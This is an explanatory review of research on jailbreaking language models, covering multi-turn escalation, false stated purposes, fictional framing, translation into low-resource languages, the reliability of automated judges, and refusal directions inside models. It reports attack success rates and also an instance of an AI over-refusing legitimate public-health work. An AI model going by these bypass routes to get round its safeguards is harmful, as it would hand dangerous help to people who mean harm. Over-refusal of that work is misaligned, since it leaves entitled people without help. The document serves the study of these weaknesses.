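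*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), from Cisco, which sells security products for AI systems, compared single messages with longer conversations on 15 closed models. Unsafe rates ranged from 2.2% to 64.9% for single messages and from 7.9% to 88.3% for conversations, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026). Enterprise DNA, a secondary source, reports that the rate rose from 3% to 25% for GPT-5.4, from 18% to 73% for Gemini 3 Pro, and from 2–4% to 11–16% for the Claude models. Gentle paraphrase in a single message succeeded 29% of the time, according to a Network World story reposted on longform.social.

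Cisco has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection, but its results are mixed. Amazon's three Nova models did better in conversations than against single messages, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Nova 2 Lite had the lowest conversational rate of all, at about 8%. The two kinds of test seem to probe partly different weaknesses, so a good score on one doesn't show that a model would do well on the other.

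News reports of these figures also need careful reading. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* reports that Cisco's researchers got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. Its headline adds that success rates "hit 88%". That matches the top of the range Cisco published in May for all 15 models, so readers shouldn't take it as the success rate for bioweapon queries in those three products.

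A conversational method's success rate can depend on how many exchanges and fresh starts it is allowed. In *MT-JailBench*, Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested five published methods on 159 harmful goals under matched conditions. With the limits that the methods' inventors had used, up to 50 exchanges, XTeaming succeeded against GPT-5 on 57% of goals. With at most ten exchanges and no fresh starts, it succeeded on 32%. Crescendo, which escalates gradually, barely changed, at 24% and 25%.

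The judge mattered even more for some methods. One method's success rate against GPT-4o fell from 87% to 18% when Zhang and colleagues required three judges to agree. With both the tighter limits and the stricter judging, the best of the five methods still succeeded against GPT-5 on 25% of goals. Generous limits and lenient judges therefore explain much of the highest published success rates, but the safeguards still have a substantial weakness without them.

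*MultiBreak* (2026) found more failures in conversations than with single messages, even with only one attempt allowed in each format. But the number of turns may not be the reason. *M2S* (2025) condensed whole conversations into single messages, which worked about as well as the originals or up to 17.5 percentage points better. The failures seem to depend on the material that builds up around the request. Spreading that material over several turns also helps against any check that examines one message at a time.

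### A false account of the purpose

A user can also keep the request the same and lie about the reason for it. Unlike a change of style, this lie changes what a sensible reply would be. If a film club member says he has already seen the film, it is fine to tell him the ending, provided he is honest. An assistant that takes his purpose into account does what a thoughtful person would do, but it has no way of checking whether he is telling the truth.

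Claiming a harmless purpose has surprisingly little effect on some models. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) reports a test of eight models on requests for help with research misconduct. The researchers rewrote 13 of the requests so that the stated goal was to improve a document rather than mislead its readers. The refusal rate fell from 44.2% to 41%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8, so the rewording may have had no effect.

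The models identified at least 94% of the rewritten requests as misconduct, yet they refused fewer than half of those with the new goal. Identifying a problem and refusing to help are evidently separate steps. Competing objectives could explain this difference, but so could safety training that never treated research misconduct as a reason to refuse.

Xu and colleagues found that the story given for a harmful request strongly affects how often models answer it. When they presented harmful requests as material for safety training, the 11 models gave harmful answers to 16% of them on average. When they presented the same requests as research for a novel, the average was 54%. Models differed widely when given the novel-writing story, with Gemini 2.5 Flash reaching 74% and OpenAI's o3 staying at 1%.

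The same story can also get past one safeguard but not another. A copy of GPT-4o acting as a filter let through 99 of the 100 safety-training requests, but GPT-4o gave no harmful answers when it received them directly.

Xu and colleagues obtained their highest average rates, between 94% and 97% on three sets of requests, by having another model surround each request with realistic detail. The method also added a scenario and instructions about the reply. They caution that their results can't show which of these additions produced the high rates.

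### When two users send the same words

Better training on wording can't solve problems like the cleaning-products question, which could come from a worried parent or a poisoner. A safeguard that receives only the text must treat both users alike. It can refuse both, answer both, or choose at random with the same odds for each.

The best policy then depends on who sends the question and what is at stake. Let *h* be the share of senders who mean harm, *B* the benefit of an answer to a harmless sender, and *C* the damage done by an answer to a harmful one. Answering does more good than harm when

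(1 − *h*)*B* > *hC*

If one sender in 1,000 means harm, refusing is the better policy only when *C* is more than 999 times *B*. Answering is clearly better for questions about bleach, since the advice prevents accidents and the warning is already on the bottle, but refusing may well be better when the request is for detailed help with a weapon that could kill thousands. Many requests lie in between, and a company has to guess at *B*, *C* and the share of senders who mean harm.

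Ordinary users don't agree on these cases either. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people about seven requests that could come from either kind of user, after explaining the risks of answering and of refusing. For a question about common gaslighting tactics from someone who feared manipulation, 50% leaned towards an answer and 13% towards refusal. For a question about how a bomb in a news story had been made, 13% leaned towards an answer and 66% towards refusal. For a question about how hackers had broken into a website, 42% were neutral or unsure. The survey is small, but people favoured refusal more when the possible damage was greater, as the inequality implies they should.

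Companies can make safeguards far too strict or far too lax. The Next Web reports that Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, who were working with information about pathogens during a hantavirus outbreak. *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Cui and colleagues that, across 32 models, those with better safety scores also tended to refuse more harmless requests. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

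The Next Web's conclusion that the balance between safety and usefulness is "structural, not solvable" is true of a yes-or-no decision about identical text. It is less convincing when a model refuses a harmful request in prose but answers it in verse, because the two versions differ and a better safeguard could learn to treat them alike. The correlation doesn't show that the trade-off is unavoidable either, because it describes models built by 2025, and a new method could improve both scores at once.

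Even when two requests have identical text, a product can do more than answer fully or refuse. Xu and colleagues suggest limited explanations that leave out the details a harmful user would need. For example, someone who fears manipulation can learn to recognise the signs without getting a script for manipulating others. This works only where the useful part can be separated from the dangerous part, so it may not help when a historian of chemistry and a bomb-maker want the same paragraph.

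Otherwise, the product needs information from outside the message, such as the earlier conversation or the account's history. This can distinguish between two people who type the same sentence, but a harmful user can start a new conversation or open a new account, and an honest newcomer has no history.

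## Does switching language still get past refusals?

A plain translation adds no new instructions or story about the user's purpose. If the model then answers a request it refused in English, the cause should be the language, a translation error, or chance. In 2023, translation alone got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 about half the time in the worst-affected language. Tests from 2026 disagree about how much of that weakness remains, partly because models differ and partly because researchers count failures differently.

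### GPT-4 in 2023

The best-known result comes from *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023). The researchers used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful requests from AdvBench, an English benchmark, into 12 languages. They sent each version to GPT-4 once and translated the replies back into English. People then sorted the replies by whether they engaged with the request, refused it, or were too confused to count as either. The table gives the results for English and nine of the other languages.

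| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Italian | 1% | 99% | 0% |
| Mandarin | 3% | 96% | 1% |
| Hindi | 7% | 92% | 2% |
| Thai | 10% | 86% | 4% |
| Bengali | 13% | 81% | 6% |
| Guarani | 16% | 18% | 66% |
| Hmong | 29% | 5% | 67% |
| Scottish Gaelic | 43% | 45% | 12% |
| Zulu | 53% | 17% | 30% |

Later accounts usually quote a different figure, 79%, which is the share of requests that drew a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages at the bottom of the table. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), for instance, describes a rise from under 1% to 79%, but this compares one attempt in English with four in other languages. Comparing English with Zulu alone is fairer and still shows a very large rise, from 1% to 53%.

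An attacker who tried all four languages would have got a harmful answer to 79% of requests. If success in each language had been independent of success in the others, the figure would have been 1 − (0.47 × 0.57 × 0.71 × 0.84), or about 84%. The two figures are close, so GPT-4 must often have answered different harmful requests in different languages. With repeated past-tense rewordings in English, by contrast, the same requests kept being refused.

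If a request has a 5% chance of getting an unsafe answer in each of ten languages, and the chances are independent, a user who tries all ten has about a 40% chance of getting at least one. If the model fails on the same requests in all ten languages, the figure stays at 5%. A company can't tell which case applies from the average unsafe rate per language.

The rates for Hmong and Guarani were low because about two-thirds of the replies were unclear, not because the safeguards were better. GPT-4 often named the language or translated the request instead of responding to it. Sometimes it misread the words, as when it took a "script" for hacking to be a script for a play. Even the harmful answers tended to be less detailed than those that a popular English role-play prompt produced. In *The Language Barrier* (2024), Shen, Tan and colleagues found the same two problems, which they called "curses":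 in low-resource languages, answers to malicious requests were more often harmful but less often relevant.

Also in 2023, Deng, Zhang, Pan and Bing introduced MultiJail, which gave researchers a standard way to test the problem. It contains 315 harmful requests, each in ten languages, covering 18 categories of harm. According to Mustafa and Wu, Deng and colleagues found that requests in low-resource languages drew harmful answers about three times as often as requests in high-resource ones. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* points out that the tripling appeared even without adversarial intent, so it would also affect people who are just asking in their own language. MultiJail counts Bengali as low-resource, whereas Yong and colleagues put it in a middle group. Each group has only a few languages, so moving one can noticeably change a group's average.

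### Newer models

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages*, a literature review from August 2026, still describes models as significantly more vulnerable in these languages and cites the 79% figure. But that figure is for GPT-4, which is long out of date, and results on its successors are much more mixed.

Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, reran MultiJail on 13 newer models. The average unsafe rate was 24.5% in low-resource languages and 22.2% in high-resource ones. The low-resource rate was therefore about 1.1 times the high-resource rate, down from three times, although some smaller models still had large gaps. The text puts every Google model's gap within one percentage point, but the accompanying list gives Gemini 3 Pro a gap of 2.8 points, so the figures for individual models need some care.

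A nearly equal average could hide large differences, but a test with some of the same languages that got past GPT-4's refusals points the same way. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), at Stellenbosch University in South Africa, translated harmful prompts into Afrikaans, Swahili, Xhosa and Zulu and tried them on ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Grok. Single translated messages were ineffective. Conversations over several turns did work, but they also worked in English, where the rates of harmful answers started at 52.7%, so an attacker who speaks English would have little need to switch language.

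Even the small versions of some commercial models now resist language switching well. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) tested prompts whose parts were in different languages. GPT-5.4-mini refused between 97.4% and 99.5% of them in each of the nine arrangements, while a Mistral model's refusal rate varied more.

Small open models, which anyone can download and run, are another matter. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) gives these refusal rates for three of them:

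| Model | Dutch | Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 95% | 86% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85% | 23% |

The "B" stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. All three models are similar in size, so size alone can't explain why Gemma lost nine points and Qwen lost 62. But size does seem to matter. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) found that, in all seven languages tested, closed models and open ones with 27 to 31 billion parameters refused more often than those with 3 to 14 billion.

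Native speakers and other human readers have also found failures. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) translated 400 English prompts into Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin and had people label the answers from six models. Most models refused less and gave more harmful answers than in English. In Pidgin, prompts involving cultural stereotypes were the most likely to get through, whereas most English benchmarks consist mainly of requests about weapons and hacking. Some of the six models were trained mainly on English and others were built for African languages, so the result doesn't apply directly to ChatGPT or Gemini.

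*Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI companies, warns that safety training can work less well outside English, particularly in low-resource languages and in prompts that mix languages. It cites a joint government exercise, led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, that translated more than 6,000 prompts into ten languages.

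### When Korean made models more cautious

Switching language can also make a harmful answer less likely. In the main experiment in *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee and colleagues at the data company Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute used 1,235 harmful tasks on subjects such as explosives, terrorism and fraud. Professional translators put them into Korean. Where a task mentioned American institutions or places, the translators also made versions with Korean equivalents, so the researchers could change the language and the national setting separately.

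They scored each answer on a list of up to seven yes-or-no questions about particular harmful details. Each question had a weight *w* of 1, 2 or 3 according to how dangerous the detail was. The score for one answer was

100 × (sum of *w* for the details it gave) ÷ (sum of all *w*)

and a safe refusal scored zero. For example, if a task had three questions with weights 3, 2 and 1, an answer containing only the detail with weight 2 would score 33. The measure therefore separates a vague answer from a dangerous one, which an ordinary unsafe rate doesn't.

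On average, the score was about ten points lower in Korean than in English. On tasks with no national setting, it fell in all of the 14 models except Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3, by as much as 28 points in Mistral Large 3. Moving the scenario from the United States to Korea lowered scores by about another four points.

Some of this was because models were more cautious in Korean. They refused more often, and refusals of harmless requests also rose, roughly doubling in some cases. But when Lee and colleagues looked only at substantive answers, 12 of the 14 models still gave less harmful content in Korean.

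The attacks themselves were another part of the explanation. Most of the harmful requests were embedded in jailbreak text, such as a role or a fictional setting, which the testers had refined in English through trial and error on American models. A translator can preserve the meaning of this text but lose whatever made it work. So Lee and colleagues removed it, leaving one or two plain sentences per task, and measured how often the models complied.

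Compliance dropped to 9.6% overall, and the average difference between the two languages shrank to 0.9 percentage points. The average was small because larger differences in opposite directions offset each other. The five closed models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, complied 4.5 points less often in Korean. The five international open models complied 6 points more often in Korean, much as the 2023 research would have predicted. Among the four models made in Korea, HyperCLOVA X complied 15 points less often in Korean and Kanana 2 about 7 points less often, while the other two barely changed.

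The international open models' lower scores in Korean therefore probably reflected a weaker attack rather than a stronger safeguard. Any study that translates English jailbreaks has the same problem. It measures what an English-speaking attacker with a translation tool can do, and may underestimate attackers who write in the target language. Lee and colleagues cite another 2026 benchmark, CAGE, in which prompts adapted to Korean culture succeeded more often than direct translations.

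Korean also has far more text available than Zulu or Yoruba. The experiment shows that switching from English doesn't always weaken refusals, but it provides little evidence about low-resource languages.

### Separating the model, the request and the language

A model's unsafe rate in a language can reflect several causes. The model might do badly in Swahili because it is careless in every language, because Swahili is hard for every model, or because one particular request was translated strangely. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. (This Stanford University team is not the one that wrote *MT-JailBench*.) They used item response theory, which exam designers use to estimate students' ability and questions' difficulty at the same time. Here the models are the students, and a safe response counts as a correct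 answer.

Their equation is

P(safe) = σ(αᵢ[(θⱼ + δⱼ_L) − (βᵢ + γ_L + τᵢ_L)])

where *i* is a request, *j* is a model and *L* is a language. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, with σ(0) equal to 50%. Inside the square brackets, the equation subtracts difficulty from ability.

- θⱼ is the model's general tendency to respond safely.
- δⱼ_L adjusts that tendency for one language. A negative value means that this model is less safe in the language than its English record would suggest.
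- βᵢ is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ_L is the extra difficulty that the language adds for all models and requests.
- τᵢ_L is the extra difficulty of one request in one language, after allowing for everything else. A mistranslation could produce a large τ, for example.
- αᵢ is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones.

In English, δ, γ and τ are all zero by definition. Suppose a model has θ = 2 and the request has β = 0 and α = 1. The chance of a safe response in English is σ(2), or 88%. If δ = −0.5, γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.5 in Swahili, the term in brackets falls to 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 and the chance falls to 62%. With α = 2, the same changes would lower the chance from 98% to 73%.

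The responses determine only the total of γ and τ, so a language that is hard in general would look identical to one in which every individual request is hard. To fix the scale, Zhang and colleagues picked the 40 requests that behaved most alike across languages and assumed that their τ values were close to zero. They also assumed that most other τ values were small unless there was strong evidence otherwise. These choices are reasonable, but the split between γ and τ partly depends on them.

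The equation was fitted to 1.9 million responses to MultiJail from 61 model configurations, with ten attempts at each prompt. In 22 of the configurations, the rate of unsafe responses was highest in English.

The 61 configurations, about a third of which are in the group of 22, came from only about 16 models. Zhang and colleagues generally ran each model at four settings that controlled how randomly it chose its words. The 22 included all 16 Grok configurations, all four from DeepSeek and two of the five from Claude. Four settings of one model will tend to behave similarly, so they provide much less evidence than four separate models would. Without Grok, the count is six out of 45.

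The Grok result looks solid. Its unsafe rate across all 16 configurations was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Failure to understand the Bengali requests doesn't seem to explain the gap, since a separate check classified just 2.2% of Grok's responses as misunderstandings, and the English unsafe rate stayed 6 to 9 points above that of every low-resource language. Zhang and colleagues also read 300 pairs of responses from configurations that did worst in English, and found that the English responses complied in detail while those in the low-resource language were short refusals.

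GPT models more often followed the older pattern and did worst in Swahili or Javanese, though their overall unsafe rates were only 4.2% to 6.6%. When the team repeated the analysis on XSafety, a different set of requests, English was again the least safe language for 22 configurations, this time out of 53. Eight GPT configurations were new to this group, and eight Grok configurations were no longer in it. A model's least safe language can therefore change with the set of requests, so it shouldn't be treated as a fixed property of the model.

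Measured translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ, although a few severe mistranslations produced some of the most extreme values. The largest values of τ clustered in requests about physical harms, such as theft and weapons. Models were also less consistent in low-resource languages, more often refusing a request on one attempt and answering it on another. A study that sends each translated request only once will therefore have noisier results in the languages of most interest.

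### Seventy-eight low-resource languages

The broadest recent test had much more worrying results. *Global Security Blind Spots* (Migone, 2026) compared English with 78 low-resource languages on ten widely deployed models. Among requests that a model had handled safely in English, mean bypass rates were 21.9% to 44.4%.

Migone is vice-president of research and innovation at Welo Data (Welo Data, 2026). The company sells multilingual training data and evaluations, so it has a commercial interest in showing that English safeguards don't carry over to other languages. In November 2025 it announced a study of ten models and 79 languages (Welo Data, 2025), and Migone's paper probably analyses the same responses. If so, all ten models date from 2025 or earlier. The company doesn't name the models in its accounts of the work, so it is hard to say how far the figures apply to current products.

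For *The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), Welo Data took prompts from five existing datasets, including AdvBench and MultiJail, translated them with commercial software, and checked a sample of the translations by hand. The study covers more than 210,000 responses, or roughly 266 per model in each language. An automated grader marked each response as safe or unsafe.

Outside English, the rate of unsafe answers rose by 20 to 25 percentage points in the worst-affected group of models, and by about 15 points or 6 to 9 points in other groups. The smallest rise, under 6 points, was in a group that gave many unsafe answers in every language, including English, so a buyer who compared only the rises would have picked the worst models.

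The company's claim that low-resource languages can make a harmful response four to five times as likely comes from the categories with the strongest English safeguards. For hate and discrimination, the rate of unsafe responses rose from below 10% in English to between 40% and 50% in several languages. A multiple that large is possible only because the English rate was so low, and it doesn't apply to the average request.

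Failures were especially common in Niger-Congo and Nilo-Saharan languages, where the company reports that the odds of an unsafe response were 60% to 90% higher than in low-resource Indo-European languages. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so the rate of unsafe responses rises by less than the odds do. If the rate were 20% in the Indo-European languages, it would be about 29% to 32% in the other two families.

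Migone acknowledges that the models' shared ordering of language families is confounded with how badly the translations break down, which he calls translation degeneracy. If software turns a request into broken text, the reply may reflect the translation more than the safeguards. The models still differed in how they responded to the families after all his controls, so broken translations can't account for everything. But the confound makes it unsafe to conclude that, say, Nilo-Saharan languages are inherently easier to exploit.

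Migone also found that the data don't support a stable ranking of the models. He estimated the bypass rate using three different rules for choosing which English responses to condition on, and nine of the ten models changed position although their responses stayed the same. A company that sells evaluations would presumably prefer a clear ranking, so these admissions make the paper more credible than the marketing around it.

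### Why a gap of zero can hide a 15% bypass rate

Migone's figures seem inconsistent with the nearly equal averages in the MultiJail rerun. The studies tested different models, requests and languages, which may explain most of the difference. They also used different measures, which can give different results even on identical data.

Suppose a model receives 100 harmful requests in English and again in translation, with these results:

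| | Unsafe in translation | Safe in translation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe in English | 8 | 12 | 20 |
| Safe in English | 12 | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The unsafe rate is 20% in both languages, so the average gap is zero. But 12 of the 80 requests that the model handled safely in English became unsafe in translation, a bypass rate of 15%. These don't change the average because another 12 requests were unsafe in English but safe in translation.

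In general, if *e* is the unsafe rate in English, *b* is the bypass rate, and *r* is the share of English failures that become safe in translation, then

gap = (1 − *e*)*b* − *er*

In the example, the gap is 0.8 × 0.15 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 0. The gap can also be negative, as it was for Grok. Because a bypass rate can't fall below zero, a study that reports only bypass rates can't show that a language made a model safer.

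The most relevant measure depends on how someone uses the product. A Zulu speaker who uses it every day is exposed to its overall unsafe rate in Zulu, so she can judge from the average gap whether she gets less protection than an English speaker. For an attacker whose request has just failed in English, the bypass rate matters. For an attacker willing to try a list of languages, the relevant figure is the chance that at least one will work, such as the 79% from 2023.

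The bypass rate also includes answers that are due to chance. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of answering any harmful request, whatever the language. Of 80 requests that it refused in one English run, it would answer about 16 in a second English run, which is a 20% bypass rate without any translation. Researchers can correct for this by repeating the English requests and counting how many refusals become answers. Only the bypass rate above that baseline is due to the language.

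Randomness is unlikely to explain all of Migone's result. If his paper does use Welo Data's responses, overall unsafe rates in that study also rose, by as much as 25 points, and random changes would not shift the average. The bypass rates of 21.9% to 44.4% probably reflect a real loss of protection, some chance variation and some broken translations, but readers can't tell from the headline figures how much each contributed.

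### Can automated judges grade the answers?

All of these rates depend on which answers are judged harmful. Few research teams can hire readers for ten languages, let alone 78, so the judge is usually a language model. Its mistakes can make the rates for two languages look different when they aren't, or hide a real difference.

For instance, suppose 10% of a model's answers are harmful in both English and Yoruba, and the judge catches all of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the safe English answers and 12% of the safe Yoruba ones, the measured unsafe rates will be about 12% and 21%. The nine-point gap comes entirely from the judge's errors. A judge that missed harmful answers in Yoruba would instead make the measured Yoruba rate too low.

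Judge models tend to agree less with people outside English. Lee and colleagues compared 14 judge models with human labels using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For 13 of the 14, kappa was lower on requests translated into Korean than on the English originals. Claude Opus 4.5's kappa fell from 0.80 to 0.65, and its own safeguards led it to refuse to grade about a fifth of the answers.

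The team settled on a panel of three judge models that decided by majority vote. The panel's harm scores correlated with human scores at 0.86 in English and 0.75 in translated Korean. To check that the Korean effect wasn't caused by errors in the judges' scoring, the team used human labels on 97 tasks. In that sample, all five tested models still scored lower in Korean, but the difference was statistically significant for only two.

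If judges struggle with Korean, they'll probably do worse in languages with much less text, where their verdicts have also been checked less thoroughly. In the Stanford study, Zhang and colleagues compared their judge, GPT-5.2, with two human evaluators on 300 responses. Kappa was about 0.96 in English and between 0.80 and 0.83 across all ten languages. That is good agreement, but it is based on only 30 responses per language. Native speakers read the Chinese, Thai and Bengali responses, and the team relied on Google Translate for the rest, including the Swahili and Javanese.

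Harmful answers may be the hardest to grade. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* reports a human audit of 185 responses that found lower agreement with the automated judge on "unsafe" labels. The paper also cautions that a drop in refusals isn't evidence of a bypass, since a model that doesn't refuse may still say nothing dangerous. This caution applies to the Dutch and Swahili figures for small open models, which count refusals and not harmful answers.

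Many teams translate the replies into English before grading them, as Yong and colleagues did. Translation software can turn a muddled reply into fluent English, or lose the detail that made a reply dangerous. *Minionese* (2026), a benchmark study of models with about eight billion parameters, warns that this step may bias its own success rates for the languages with the least available text.

Some replies are hard to label as either safe or unsafe. In one condition of *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, 35% of the audited Igbo and Swahili answers from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were garbled or barely fluent, and another 9% misunderstood the request. If a judge limited to those two labels marks such answers safe, a model can appear well protected simply because it is bad at Igbo. The Yoruba and Pidgin study avoided this by having people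 label comprehension and helpfulness separately from harm. It concluded that much of the apparent safety in low-comprehension settings was a failure to engage with the request. Such a model could become more dangerous as its Yoruba improves, unless its refusals improve too.

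## Why would a model that understands a request fail to refuse it in another language?

A model has to understand what the user wants before it can refuse a request because of its content, and small models often fail to do this in some languages. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy asked models to write English summaries of harmful requests and label their intent. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of the English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language. Larger open models and closed models recovered 60.1% to 94.7%.

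But misunderstanding a request tends to make the answer less harmful. When the small models understood a request in one of these four languages, they gave harmful answers about as often as in English (71.0% compared with 67.9%). When they didn't understand it, the rate fell from 63.8% in English to 53.7%. That is still high, probably because each model also had a web page that helped with the harmful task.

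Poor comprehension therefore doesn't explain why a model that refuses a request in English would give a fluent, harmful answer in Swahili. The model may understand the words but not recognise the harm, or it may recognise the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal. Both explanations are more specific versions of mismatched generalisation, but they call for different repairs. A model that doesn't recognise harm in Swahili has to learn to do so, whereas a small adjustment might be enough to make a model refuse if it already recognises the harm weakly.

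### How to score harmfulness inside a model

As a model processes a request, each layer represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Researchers treat each list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, where requests the model processes similarly lie close together.

To find a harmfulness direction in this space, they run a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones through the model, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other:

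v = (μ_H − μ_N) / ‖μ_H − μ_N‖

Here μ_H is the average for harmful requests and μ_N the average for harmless ones. Dividing by the length of the difference makes v exactly one unit long. A new request with activations h then gets a projection score,

s = h · v

which means multiplying each number in h by the matching number in v and adding up the results. A higher score puts the request further towards the harmful side.

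Researchers first used this method mainly on English. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that adding one such direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless requests. In experiments, reducing activity along these directions weakens refusal in many languages, which is evidence that the directions help cause refusals.

Suppose the film club's assistant has a direction for requests that would give away an ending, and that it refuses any request scoring 6 or more. Real models have no such sharp cut-off, but it makes the example easier to follow. Three requests for an ending and three harmless questions might score as follows:

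| Language | Requests for an ending | Harmless questions | Endings withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Swahili | 3, 4, 5 | −1, 0, 1 | 0 of 3 |

In Swahili, every request for an ending still scores higher than every harmless question, so a cut-off of 2 would separate them. But no request reaches the current cut-off of 6, so the assistant gives away all three endings. Lowering the cut-off to 2 in every language would make the assistant refuse two harmless questions in English.

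Researchers often measure separation using AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In the example, AUC is 1 in both languages, even though the model refuses every harmful request in English and none in Swahili, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The average gap between the groups shrinks from 6 in English to 4 in Swahili. A study that measures the gap and finds weaker separation can therefore be right about the same model as a study that measures AUC and finds that separation survives.

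### A test in 23 languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, June 2026) tests the two explanations most directly. The study used three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and sorted 23 languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each had more than 1% of the archive. The six low-resource languages, Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba, each had less than 0.1%. The models received 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests in every language.

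The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model refused.

| Model | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5% | 92.5% | 70.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5% | 69.8% | 32.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6% | 74.4% | 28.8% |
| Average | 87.9% | 78.9% | 43.9% |

The models refused only about 10% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages, so in most of those languages they still treated harmful and harmless requests differently. Qwen in Amharic was an exception, refusing 4.4% of harmful requests and 5.4% of harmless ones. An automated judge identified the refusals. People who checked 600 of its verdicts disagreed with 45, and in 32 of those the judge had labelled a response a refusal when the person had not, so the true refusal rates may be a little lower.

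Aziz and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to score requests in all 23. AUC was above 0.85 in most languages and well above 0.5 even in the worst cases, including some where the model refused fewer than a quarter of harmful requests. Scores were lower overall in the low-resource languages, much as in the film example. Pushing the activations towards the harmful side increased refusals, but low-resource languages needed a stronger push before refusals peaked.

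If the signal is present but shifted, a few examples in each language might correct the shift. To test this, the researchers trained a small classifier on the high-resource languages, using ten harmfulness-related directions instead of one. They then adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language. Their method didn't change the model's weights. Instead, while the model was answering, it pushed the activations towards refusal if the classifier had flagged the request as harmful, and away from refusal if it hadn't.

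| Low-resource languages | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9% | 9.9% |
| Classifier using high-resource examples only | 54.5% | 10.1% |
| With 32 examples per class in the target language | 67.2% | 12.7% |

Such a large improvement from 64 examples would be hard to explain if the models had no information about harm in these languages. The examples mattered most for Llama. The high-resource classifier alone shrank the gap between its refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests from 26.6 points to 19.0, but adding the target-language examples raised it to 41.5.

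The models still answered about a third of harmful requests, and the reasons differed by model. In Gemma, 94% of the remaining failures were requests that the classifier had wrongly labelled harmless. In Qwen, 68% were requests that the classifier had correctly flagged but the model answered anyway, even after its activations were pushed towards refusal. The clearest case is Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 84% of harmful requests, yet the model still answered more than half of all harmful requests.

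The title's claim of "action failures, not representation failures" is therefore too strong. The experiment rules out a complete absence of harm information as the cause of many failures, but it doesn't show that the signal was good enough in every case. Gemma's remaining errors suggest that it sometimes wasn't.

It is also unclear how well the models knew the languages. Aziz and colleagues report that their method barely changed scores on a general-knowledge test in Swahili, Amharic, Sinhala and Yoruba. But those scores were only 23% to 35%, and guessing among the four options would get about 25%. Scores that low can't fall much further, so the test can't reveal much damage. The scores may be low because the models handle these languages badly, or because the test format didn't suit them.

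### Evidence that the signal is weaker

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, had already compared 14 languages in the same three models. They found that refusal directions were roughly parallel across languages, so a direction computed from English could also change refusals in a language such as Thai. They attributed the failures outside English mainly to poor separation between harmful and harmless requests. The harmful requests that models answered lay in the region between the two groups.

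Their measure of separation was the silhouette score. For each request, it is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

where a is the average distance to other requests in the same group and b is the average distance to the other group. A score near 1 means two tight, distinct groups, and a score near 0 means that they overlap. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Language | Silhouette score | Harmful requests answered |
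|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9% |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9% |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0% |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9% |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5% |

English has by far the best separation by silhouette score, as the explanation predicts. But Yoruba comes second, even though Llama answered harmful requests in Yoruba about 24 times as often as in German. Wang and colleagues attribute Yoruba's high score to its harmful requests forming a compact cluster, which raises the score even though the groups are poorly separated. They may be right, but then the score is an unreliable measure of the separation their explanation depends on. Gemma's results fit their account better, since Yoruba had both the lowest separation and the highest rate of harmful requests answered.

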